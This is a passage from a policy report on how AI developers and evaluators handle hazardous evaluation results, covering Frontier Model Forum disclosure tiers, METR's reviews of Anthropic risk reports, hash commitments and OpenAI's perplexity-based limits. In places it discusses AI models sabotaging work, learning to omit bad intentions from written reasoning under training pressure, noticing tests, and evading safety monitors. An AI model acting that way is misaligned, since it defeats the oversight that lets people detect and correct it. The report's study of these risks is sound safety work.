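| Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other AI developers, key vendors and go-betweens | Detailed methods | Full accounts of how an attack might happen, detailed results, and elicitation methods |
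| Private | Those responsible for preventing the harm, such as the model's developer or a national security agency | Training data and private test sets | Specific weaknesses in a model |

Suppose an evaluator tests three models and all of them refuse dangerous requests. It can name all three in public. But if one of them answers whenever a user phrases the request in a certain way, naming it would show attackers which model to target. The evaluator would then give the details only to people who need them to act. It could tell its trusted network that it had found a weakness, without identifying the model or the method. Once the developer had fixed the weakness, or after a set time such as 12 months, the evaluator could share the details more widely.

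This advice is harder to follow when nobody can fix the weakness. The Forum favours naming models that are already public, because outside experts can help reduce the danger, but it also warns against drawing attention to models with poor safeguards. Some open-weight models are both public and poorly safeguarded. Their developers cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded, so those copies will be no safer after 12 months.

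In its footnotes, the Forum also allows evaluators to keep the exact branch of biology private or describe the participants only in general terms, depending on the results. A reader cannot tell whether an evaluator withheld these details out of caution or left them out through carelessness, so the evaluator should at least say that it withheld them.

### Claims that a model lacks an ability

When a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, some experts want the developer to disclose more in every category. One reason is that the details are less hazardous, since a description of how a model failed to help with an attack is of little use to an attacker.

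Another reason is that such claims need more checking. A model that solves a hard problem without cheating or having seen the answer has shown that it can, but a failure may mean only that the testers didn't try hard enough to bring the ability out. In the earlier example of 200 biology questions, better elicitation raised the score from 40 to 60 percent, which could be enough to put a model past a danger threshold. Readers can judge the claim only if they know what the testers tried.

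The argument is weaker for test questions and elicitation methods, because they can be reused on later models. A training set that fails to make this year's model dangerous might succeed with next year's. A developer that claims its model lacks a dangerous capability should therefore describe its testers' effort in detail, but it may still have good reason to restrict access to the materials they used.

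If developers follow this advice, a company that publishes full evaluations of three models and then almost nothing about a fourth will give readers a strong hint that the fourth is dangerous. For a model that crosses a danger threshold, the Forum suggests that researchers could keep most of the potentially harmful details private and publish only high-level information, such as the overall level of risk. Publishing the risk level is important because the public would otherwise see a great deal of evidence about safe models and none about dangerous ones.

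### How far to trust an industry scheme

The Forum's members are AI developers, so the scheme reflects the views of the companies whose disclosures it covers. It lets them keep a test private because the test contains hazardous knowledge or because it is proprietary, and the Forum gives both reasons for keeping training data private. A company could therefore follow the scheme exactly while withholding something only to protect its business.

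The Forum lists the kinds of people who belong in a trusted network, but it does not explain how someone joins or who may refuse them. Its only example of such a network is the Forum itself. An academic who has criticised the Forum's members might reasonably wonder whether they would be admitted.

The scheme is also deliberately cautious. Information moves to a wider audience only with high confidence that sharing it will not create an information hazard or an attention hazard. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to publish, even if the hazard is small and secrecy would have serious drawbacks. There is a good case for that rule in biology, where a mistake could kill many people and defences spread slowly, but it would be a poor rule for time horizons or mathematics scores.

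Many of the experts would have published elicitation methods, but because this caution makes secrecy the default, those opposed only had to prevent a consensus. The Forum does allow evaluators to publish the hours they spent and general principles, such as whether the model could use tools. These details can show whether the testers made a serious effort, but another team couldn't repeat the work from them. A better rule would at least make well-known techniques public automatically.

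Even so, a company that adopted the whole scheme might well disclose more than it does now. The Forum wants evaluators to publish the human scores they compared a model with, the level of risk before and after safeguards, and the participants' expertise. Ho and Berg had complained that companies' reports did not say who had tried to make the model misbehave, and the Forum puts that kind of detail in the public tier. But the scheme is voluntary, and the Forum calls it preliminary.

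### Summaries, redactions and delays

The simplest way to release part of a result is to publish scores and keep the questions private. This protects the test, but a single average can hide the most important change. Suppose a test has 180 easy questions and 20 hard ones. An older model and a newer one each answer 139 of the easy questions correctly, but the older model gets one of the hard questions and the newer model gets nine. The overall score rises only from 70 to 74 percent, while the score on the hard questions rises from 5 to 45 percent. The producer can show this change without revealing any questions by publishing a separate score for each level of difficulty.

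Redaction suits a document that is mostly harmless. A good redaction shows where text was removed and why. Anthropic did this in a February 2026 report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. The report has five redactions, each with a footnote. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) explains that Anthropic made four of them to protect intellectual property and one for public safety.

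METR mostly agreed with these labels. It found that one of the four passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and it would have labelled the fifth "public safety and operational security". The second correction matters because withholding a passage about a company's own security protects the company as well as the public, and readers should know that.

Delay works best when someone is fixing the problem in the meantime. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious security flaws in other organisations' software. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, reported that more than 99 percent of these flaws still had no patch. They described some of the flaws only in general terms and promised to publish the details within 135 days of reporting each flaw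 to those affected.

A deadline like this stops a delay from becoming permanent and gives the software's maintainers a reason to hurry. It can also expose users to attack before they have a patch. Anthropic (2026) reports that by 2 November it had told maintainers about 5,087 flaws and knew of patches for 629, about 12 percent. Many of the reports were recent, so the share patched should rise, but some deadlines will probably pass before a fix is ready.

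The promise also has a gap, because the deadline is counted from when Anthropic reports a flaw, not from when its model finds one. Its models had found 37,966 possible flaws by November, and outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them. Anthropic blames slow human review, which is plausible, but a less honest company could keep a finding secret indefinitely by never reporting it. A producer can close this gap by adding a second, longer deadline that starts at discovery.

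### Managed access to dangerous data

Some outsiders need the full data rather than a summary or redacted copy, and managed access lets them apply for it. Biology has one of the clearest examples.

Companies that make DNA to order screen customers' orders so that nobody can buy the genes for a toxin. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues call this screening a key choke point in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*. In 2023, two Microsoft scientists, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann, were preparing a case study for an AI safety workshop. With the biochemist David Baker, they used AI to write altered genetic sequences for a known toxin. They sent the sequences to four DNA companies, and nearly all of the potentially harmful sequences passed the screening, according to The Tech (2025).

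They took a paper about this to the workshop. Greg McKelvey, who then led biosecurity work at the US National Security Council, advised them not to distribute it. Publishing it then would have revealed to attackers a weakness in the defences that nobody had yet fixed.

Wittmann and his co-authors waited about two years to publish while a team from several sectors developed better screening software and put it into use. They then described both the problem and the fix in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science* on 2 October 2025.

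The paper is public, but the authors and the journal withheld some information and restricted access to the data and software. WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* reports that they asked a nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), to decide who gets access. Applicants must show IBBIS that they have a legitimate need. A company that screens DNA orders would be an obvious candidate, since it would want to test its software against the sequences.

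This arrangement takes the decision away from the people with the most to lose from criticism. If Microsoft had kept the data, it could have refused a researcher who doubted its findings. But IBBIS is not completely separate from the authors. In a Microsoft podcast, Horvitz introduced Tessa Alexanian, one of his co-authors, as IBBIS's technical lead. She probably understands the data better than almost anyone, which helps in judging applications, but someone else should judge those from people who want to challenge the paper.

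Anthropic used a simpler form of managed access for Mythos Preview itself. It limited the model to roughly 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services, according to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026). This was meant to let important software companies repair their products before attackers had a similar model. A developer that chooses who gets access can act quickly, but it can also favour its business partners, and outsiders would struggle to notice.

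An institute that wants to offer managed access to a hazardous test set could ask applicants who they are, where they work, what they plan to do, and why the public summary is not enough. It could promise an answer within a month and let a different person hear appeals. It could also publish the number of applications and refusals each year, so that people would see a problem if it had refused every applicant who did not work for an AI company.

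### What an outside reader can confirm

Most readers will never qualify for access to the full text, but a reviewer can read it under a confidentiality agreement and tell the public whether the cuts were reasonable. METR has done this for several of Anthropic's risk reports.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists four criteria for judging Anthropic's redactions: what kind of information Anthropic removed, whether its stated reasons were right, whether the cuts struck a fair balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether any hidden passage affected METR's own disagreements with the report. METR used the same criteria for the Opus 4.6 sabotage report.

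| Review | What Anthropic kept private | What METR confirmed | What METR could not confirm or did not check |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, October 2025 | Details of training, data filtering, differences between models, and internal research | Anthropic had marked the cuts, and they matched its stated reasons | The accuracy of Anthropic's compute estimates |
| METR, March 2026 | Five passages | The hidden text had little influence on METR's conclusions | Whether Anthropic should have included other facts that it shared only in private |
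| METR, May 2026 | No marked passages, but much of the evidence behind the report | Anthropic's summaries generally matched what it had shared with METR | Whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out |

The first review confirmed that no text had been cut beyond the passages marked with black bars, which only someone with the original could check. METR also persuaded Anthropic to describe, in general terms, the hidden evidence about how far Opus 4 differed from earlier models, because METR's conclusions depended on that evidence.

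METR's questions also led to a correction. Anthropic had said that it put only negligible training pressure on the model's written reasoning. A model penalised for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out, which would make its reasoning a poor guide to what it will do. When METR asked for more detail, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

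METR had less success in checking Anthropic's answers against what the company's staff believed. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen the official answers, so that it could notice any contradiction. By the time it published the review, it had interviewed only one volunteer, whose account was broadly consistent with the company's.

The March review made public some facts that Anthropic had left out of its report. For example, Anthropic had scanned Opus 4.6's training environments for anything that might reward the model for seeking power. It told METR privately that the scan had failed for 4 percent of them, and that a basic human check had found nothing more worrying in those. METR was mostly reassured, and its review showed readers why.

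In its summary of that review, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe caused by the model's own misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. Its confidence came partly from evidence that anyone could see. METR said it would have been less confident if people had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

### A survey that looked better than it was

The May review examined Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 could not automate research. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the most important question, which was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

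The lowest answer available was "unlikely", which covered any probability below 50 percent. If an employee saw a 45 percent chance that the model met the threshold, that answer would have counted as evidence that the model was safe. Five of the 16 participants initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic followed up with those five, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

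METR found that Anthropic had counted one of the five as a no even though that person had never directly answered the question. METR expected Anthropic to correct this. It saw no sign that the company had put strong pressure on the other four, but it had received only summaries of those conversations. It also noted that contacting only the people who gave worrying answers could bias the results.

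METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low, but it thought the report's evidence was inadequate and said it would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone. It was persuaded by its own tests and by months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. Readers of the public version would have seen a unanimous survey, with no way to find out what was wrong with it.

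### Who controls the reviewer

A company that shows outsiders confidential information will want to check what they publish. For the 2025 review, Anthropic could inspect METR's text before publication and made no changes. For both 2026 reviews, it could veto publication altogether. METR said this was because the review process was still a pilot. METR reworded one minor point in the March review to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model, and nothing was removed from the May review.

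Even if a veto is never used, a reviewer may soften a criticism to avoid having the whole review blocked. But Anthropic let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none appeared. METR wants future agreements to cover only the removal of sensitive information.

Companies could leave another METR pilot more easily. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) used non-public information from several developers, and any of them could leave silently before approving the use of its information. They could also redact or anonymise that information, and METR mentioned this only if it considered the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledged that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. If a company with alarming results had left, readers would have seen a more reassuring report without knowing why.

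Someone also has to request a review. thezvi (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could request an outside review of the August 2026 report but had not done so. METR later reviewed two sections of that report in October and November. Laws on redaction, or evaluators who work inside a company, could make such reviews depend less on the company's goodwill.

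Each outside reviewer adds another way for a secret to leak. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models, and had later probed its computer systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. A company can reasonably ask reviewers to prove that their security is good, but it should not use the risk of a leak to refuse every reviewer.

### Committing to a hidden document

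A developer can also prove, without showing a document to anyone, that it has not changed the document since a certain date. It does this with a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a public formula calculates from a file. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different string. If the formula is a good one, nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same string or to recover the file from the string.

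The developer writes its document and publishes only the hash. Later it releases the document, and anyone can run the same formula on it and compare the two strings. If they match, the developer must have had exactly that text when it published the hash.

In an Anthropic post on 7 April 2026, Carlini and colleagues withheld the details of various flaws and methods of attack. They recognised that this made some of their claims hard to verify, so they published hashes of the documents describing the flaws and methods, calculated with a standard formula called SHA-3. One hash was for a flaw in software that runs virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share one physical machine. They did not name the software because its users had no patch. They promised to replace each hash with a link to its document once disclosure was complete, and by 20 August at the latest for any flaw that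 Anthropic had already reported when the post appeared.

Anthropic has since built a public ledger with 7,349 entries, one for each software flaw that it has reported or plans to report. At first an entry shows only a hash and a date. After Anthropic tells the software's maintainer about the flaw, it adds the flaw's severity and the date of discovery. When the disclosure period ends, it adds the name of the software and the type of flaw.

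A matching hash does not prove that the document is true. A developer could describe an imaginary flaw, publish the hash and reveal the same false text six months later. Experts can test a claim about a software flaw after the reveal, but they may have nothing to test if the claim is "our staff ran this evaluation 50 times".

A hash also doesn't show that the developer has revealed everything. A forecaster could publish hashes of ten different predictions and later reveal only the one that came true. Anthropic's ledger makes this trick harder because withdrawn entries keep their hashes and are marked as withdrawn, so readers can count them. But the ledger covers less than a fifth of the possible flaws that Anthropic's models have found.

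Anthropic warns that the "date committed" in its ledger comes from its own records and may be earlier than the day it calculated or first listed the hash. To prove the date, an outsider needs a copy of the ledger that someone outside Anthropic saved at the time.

Hashing alone doesn't hide a result that outsiders can guess. Suppose a developer publishes the hash of the sentence "The model scored 62.4 percent." There are only 1,001 possible scores from 0 to 100 with one decimal place, so anyone who guessed the wording could hash every version in less than a second and find the match. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to the sentence before hashing it, and revealing the number along with the sentence.

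Hashes are more useful when an outside reviewer can inspect some of the hidden results. A developer could publish the hashes of 1,000 results and let a reviewer choose 50 at random to inspect in private. The developer could not replace a bad result with a better one after seeing the reviewer's choice. If 10 percent of the results were false and the reviewer could recognise a false one, the reviewer would have about a 99.5 percent chance (1 − 0.9⁵⁰) of finding at least one.

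The sample that outsiders check has to be random for their findings to apply to the rest. Outside firms judged 94.2 percent of the suspected flaws they reviewed for Anthropic to be real. But Anthropic gave priority to the most serious ones, so the rate among the 31,590 that those firms have not reviewed could be quite different.

### Signs that an exception is being abused

Outsiders can first check whether the producer gives a reason for withholding. A producer should be able to say whether it fears misuse, acceleration or a loss of business, even if it cannot describe the details. Sometimes stating the reason publicly would reveal the secret. Horvitz and Wittmann could not have announced in 2023 why they were holding back their paper without revealing that the screening had failed. But they could explain it to government officials and the companies that needed to act. A producer that won't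 give its reasons to anyone deserves much less patience.

An exception should also have an end date, or at least a review date. The Frontier Model Forum suggests a time limit for weaknesses in a model but none for elicitation methods, so a trusted network could keep those methods to itself for years after they had become common knowledge. A producer may extend a deadline in good faith because a repair is taking longer than expected, but repeated extensions are suspicious if nobody is working on a repair.

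Having no outside reader is a worse sign, especially when a company has money at stake. There is nearly always someone who could read the material safely, such as a government institute or a specialist under a confidentiality agreement. A company may object to a particular reviewer but should then suggest another. The reviewer must also be free to say publicly if the company refused to answer a question or ended the review early.

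The most serious sign is a pattern of publishing good news and withholding bad news. Google DeepMind would be an example if the anonymous allegation that it blocked research unflattering to its Gemini model is true. Outsiders can't easily judge a single case, because bad news about a model's safety is often more hazardous to publish than good news. But that hazard can justify withholding only the dangerous details, so a developer can still publish that a model crossed a threshold.

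A company can make this pattern easy to detect by announcing its evaluations before it runs them. If it lists 20 tests in January and publishes 12 encouraging results in June, readers know to ask about the other eight.

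## Measurements that only the developers hold

Announcing tests in advance helps only with models that outsiders know about. Developers also use unreleased models, and outsiders cannot ask about a missing result for a model they have never heard of.

### Why the public record lags

Outside evaluators can usually test a model only once its developer offers access. By then the developer has already tested it and often used it in its own research. A public chart of the best AI systems therefore shows only the best released systems, and it lags behind what developers have internally by however long they wait to release it.

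A longer wait before release can look like slower progress. Suppose a company's best model gains two points a month on some test. If the company releases each model after three months, public scores trail its best model by six points. If safety problems then lengthen the wait to nine months, the gap grows to 18 points, and outsiders see no improvement for six months.

In November 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release (Mills 2026, *AI employees sound alarm*). According to the report, some people at the companies wanted to keep future models for internal use only, and others wanted to stop training new ones. The report relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources. People who are worried may be more willing to talk to a reporter, so readers cannot tell how common these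 views are. In comments that did not address the size of the gap between internal and public models, an OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

Some public evidence supports this. Mills notes that an unreleased OpenAI model helped prove hundreds of mathematical results, and that unreleased models carried out the attack on Hugging Face.

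METR's chart of benchmark scores at Anthropic gives a rough idea of the gap for two models. dprkay (2026) noticed in *dprkay's Shortform* that two of the unreleased models on the chart each share a date with a public model. The scores in each pair differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the chart's recent rate of 29 points a year. That is much less than the gap Mills's sources describe, but dprkay suspects that each pair is two versions of the same underlying model. The comparison also leaves out anything Anthropic finished after METR's assessment ended on 29 October.

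### What OpenAI published

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published one of the figures that outsiders had lacked. In the essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki released OpenAI's record of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate the measure. The tester looks up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results. For *n* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ:

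log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Suppose a model assigned probabilities of 50, 80 and 10 percent to the next three tokens of a program. The negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 0.22 and 2.30. Their average, the log-perplexity, is 1.07, which gives a perplexity of 2.9. This is about the same uncertainty as a choice among three equally likely tokens.

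The conversion depends on the base of the logarithm. OpenAI treats its figure as equivalent to cross-entropy loss, which Raschka defines with natural logarithms, so the table uses natural logarithms too. If the figures used base-2 logarithms instead, the perplexity would be 1.99 for GPT-3.5 and 1.88 for GPT-4. The last column is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model assigned to the correct tokens.

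| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | 37 percent |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | 40 percent |
| The model that began solving open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 2.14 | 47 percent |
| Where Pachocki expects further major abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50 to 51 percent |

The small drop in loss from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 compounds over a long passage. A drop of 0.08 per token makes a model about 3,000 times (e⁸) as likely to produce a particular 100-token passage exactly.

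Pachocki said he used results from the held-out sample of OpenAI's own code because the company relies on those numbers most, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. He conceded that code is a poor guide to the general ability of older models such as GPT-2. It may also overstate the general ability of newer ones. Raschka mentions that developers adjust the amount of code in the training mix, and a model trained on more code could do better on this test without improving at much else.

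Companies usually guard such figures as trade secrets, as Hindustan Times noted. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing them gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but he thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. Xataka's *OpenAI le ha puesto un número a la inteligencia de sus modelos* suggested that OpenAI also wanted to stay in the news and become the reference point for its rivals. Neither motive would make the numbers wrong, but a company that hopes to set the standard has a reason to prefer a measure it already tracks.

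### How fast is the loss falling?

Two days later, METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis of the 13 models in OpenAI's record. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the data, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

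The difference matters for anyone planning a safety limit. A developer at 0.76 would reach Pachocki's window of 0.68 to 0.70 in about five to six months at the newer rate, compared with roughly three to four years at the older rate.

Whether the newer rate will last depends on what caused it. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argued that METR should have considered a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this view, the company fixed its problems, applied the ideas it had saved up, and used computing power it already had. If so, the newer rate would last only until OpenAI had caught up.

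OpenAI's account is close to gw's. Free Press Journal reports that a footnote in the essay attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to automation. But Pachocki warned that AI could bring an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, so he does not seem to expect a return to the old rate.

The philosopher Toby Ord raised the possibility that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubted this but noted two reasons for caution. OpenAI admits that its test set is small. It also changed its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for the change. (Mowshowitz writes under the name thezvi.)

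Raschka wanted to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. If the loss fell because OpenAI used far more compute, that would support the idea of catching up, whereas a much larger improvement per unit of compute than before would make better methods the likelier cause. OpenAI's rivals could also learn from the compute figures how efficiently the company trains its models.

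### Limits based on loss

In addition to publication, Pachocki proposed "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross these limits until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone was a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. He expects current monitoring methods to get worse as models improve, and models to get better at noticing when someone is testing them. He did not set a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

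Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the essay the most important thing the company had published in a while. METR's Ajeya Cotra was glad to have the data and thought perplexity was a natural basis for limits. Tenobrus, who works at METR but was speaking personally, was less sure about perplexity but preferred it to compute, because much of the recent acceleration seems to have come from using compute more efficiently, which a cap on compute alone wouldn't limit.

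Comparing models from different companies is difficult because the companies use different tokenizers. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict the same file equally well, each with a total loss of 900. One splits the file into 1,000 tokens and has a loss of 0.90 per token. The other splits it into 1,300 and has a loss of 0.69 per token, which puts it inside Pachocki's window. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove the difference, and several people defending the proposal replied that adjusting for it was not hard.

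Differences in data are harder to adjust for. Developers differ in what they train on and what they test on, as Pachocki acknowledged, and companies are unlikely to give competitors their private code for testing. An independent body could keep a common test set and have every developer run it under supervision, but it would have to keep the text out of everyone's training data.

A bigger problem is that perplexity misses most of what happens after pretraining. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* quotes Pachocki's admission that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores on OpenAI's chart although they came out almost three years apart, so Mowshowitz concluded that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between had come from later training and the move to reasoning models. A limit based only on perplexity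 would have reflected very little of that progress.

Nobody knows where to put the limit, either. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime advocate of stopping frontier AI development, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Pachocki made much the same point in the essay, but as a reason to track the measure. The lowest achievable loss is also unknown, because some of the text is inherently unpredictable. As models approach that minimum, the same fall in loss would mean a larger gain in intelligence, so equally spaced limits would become less and less cautious.

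Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thought developers could cheat by raising a model's perplexity while barely reducing the abilities they cared about. Davidmanheim replied that perplexity was harder to game than most alternatives, but agreed that a company could game it easily by spoiling the model's score on a known test set. Stein-Perlman also objected that a limit on finished models lets a company keep improving its methods during the pause. If someone stole those methods, the pause could end suddenly. He preferred caps on compute.

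These objections weaken the case for the limits much more than the case for publication. Mowshowitz expected the data to be useful even if companies could not be compared at first, because readers can learn a lot from how a single company's results change from one model to the next. He urged Anthropic and Google to publish their data.

On 4 December, Anthropic released its own loss curve, which also falls over time, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said he was responding in kind. He called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he listed three drawbacks to using it as the basis for a limit, and he stressed that it does not depend on reinforcement learning.

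### Who leads the research at Anthropic

Anthropic had already published a different kind of internal figure in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. The post estimated the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does the work under human supervision. The estimated share rose from less than 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August.

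This index bears more directly on whether AI is speeding up its own development, but it depends on judging whether Claude led a piece of work or merely helped. Anthropic disclosed that it used its own models to make these ratings.

A small bias in the rater could matter. If the rater wrongly credited Claude with a tenth of the work that people had led, and made no other mistakes, the true share in August would be about 18 percent. The February figure is some evidence against such a bias, because the same rater would have reported at least 10 percent that month even if Claude had led nothing. A steady bias therefore cannot explain the rise, but a change of rater or a different mix of work in the sample could.

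Outsiders cannot check either possibility without the records of the work, which contain the research Anthropic most wants to protect. An outside reviewer could rate a random sample of perhaps 200 pieces of work without seeing the model's ratings, and publish only how often the two sets of ratings matched. The reviewer would also need to report whether the percentage of work led by Claude is a share of tasks or of working time. If Claude leads many short tasks and people lead a few long projects, the share of tasks would make research look more automated than the share of working time would.

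### What developers could disclose about internal use

A loss curve and an automation index cover only part of what outsiders would want to know. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller list. It covers models that do privileged work inside a company, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining the systems that run the models. It includes models the public can also use, because a released model can still do dangerous work inside the company.

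Their framework has four categories. The table takes one item from each.

| Category | Item to disclose | Benefit | Risk | How to reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | The share of the computing power for running models internally that goes to these privileged models | Shows how fast the company is automating its research | Reveals strategy and may push rivals to do the same | Publish a general or normalised figure, or report it privately |
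| Usage | How long models work without human steering | Indicates how much damage an accident could do | Reveals how the company works and may attract regulators' attention | Publish a summary and give the details to trusted outsiders |
| Safety mitigations | How the company has tried to defeat its own safeguards | Lets experts find weaknesses | Shows an attacker or a misaligned model what to exploit | Publish a redacted account and send the rest through secure channels |
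| Governance | Roughly how many employees have access, and how senior they are | Helps outsiders judge the risk from insiders and the concentration of power | Reveals sensitive details or weak internal controls | Publish a summary and let reviewers see the details in confidence |

The benefit in the third row has been seen in practice. David Rein of METR spent three weeks in 2026 attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

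Charnock and colleagues accept that companies may not answer everything at once, so they picked out four questions that offer a lot of benefit for little risk. The questions are how internal models' abilities differ from those of public ones, what safeguards are in place, which worrying behaviours the company watches for and how it would respond, and what proportion of changes to the training process for frontier models a human expert reviews. A company would answer every 90 days, or sooner if its use of internal models changed significantly, because reports tied to a model's release would miss work that never leads to a release.

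The weakest part of the framework is its treatment of embarrassing information. Charnock and colleagues suggest that outside reviewers could agree to keep their findings confidential, so that companies fear outside review less. That may well produce franker conversations, but it also lets a company hide poor safety practices from the public to protect its reputation. A reviewer could instead agree to keep a specific vulnerability secret until the company fixes it, but remain free to say publicly that the company's controls were inadequate.

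Reports are also hard to verify. Charnock and colleagues think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written record could later be used against them. This argument is more convincing for claims that someone will eventually test than for claims about a model that never leaves the company.

### Would disclosure help less careful rivals?

The main argument against detailed disclosure is that it could help other AI developers advance. Anthropic gave this reason for redacting METR's assessment, according to the METR statement on uncutnews.ch. A careful developer that reveals which research directions are most productive may lose its lead to a company that spends less on safety. The careful developer would then have less time to work on safety, and the less careful one would be building the most capable models. This adds a concern about who benefits to the general worry about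 acceleration.

Charnock and colleagues take the danger particularly seriously when a company reports moving a lot of computing power to internal AI research, because its rivals might feel compelled to follow. They reply that a company can publish a rougher figure, wait before publishing, or send the details only to a regulator or an evaluator bound by a confidentiality agreement. They think these measures deal with most of the risk.

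The reply works for most of the framework. A rival learns little about building a better model from the number of employees with access to one or the share of code changes that a person reviews. The argument about rivals justifies private reporting of how a company allocates its compute and where in training it uses its models, but it is a poor reason to say nothing about safeguards.

Events in late 2026 also suggest that what a company gives up by disclosing measurements depends on who else discloses. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, strongly suspected that the unredacted version of METR's assessment contained Anthropic's equivalent of OpenAI's perplexity scores. He had no inside information, but METR had access to a range of pretraining measurements. If he was right, Anthropic kept this kind of figure out of METR's report, then published one weeks later, in December, after OpenAI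 had done so first. Two companies that both publish give up little relative to each other, but a third that publishes nothing still learns from both, which is a good argument for making disclosure compulsory.

### What the law requires

Charnock and colleagues summarise three sets of rules that now cover the internal use of frontier models. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework on their websites describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Developers must also send the state quarterly summaries of these assessments, which stay confidential. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

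New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses almost the same words about internal use and also requires confidential quarterly summaries.

Companies can sign a voluntary EU code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a report on each model that includes how they have used it, and expect to use it, to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. They must also report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity.

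| | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | The safety framework | Quarterly summaries of risk from internal use, and incident reports |
| RAISE Act (New York) | The safety framework | Quarterly summaries of risk from internal use |
| EU code of practice | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | Full model reports and incident reports |

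SB 53 allows a developer to redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe and justify each redaction, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The EU code lets signatories remove material from their public summaries if publishing it would weaken their safety measures or reveal sensitive commercial information.

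Both sets of rules therefore let companies withhold information for commercial secrecy alone. California's requirement to explain each redaction is useful because a company must say whether it is protecting the public or its business. But SB 53 does not require an outside evaluation, so readers may have no independent assessment of whether the explanation is true.

Charnock and colleagues note that SB 53 and the EU code also don't specify which facts about internal use a company should disclose or make public. A company could comply by describing its risk assessment in general terms, without mentioning how long its models work unsupervised. Regulators could ask about each of the four categories when they receive the existing quarterly reports.

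### Evaluators inside the companies

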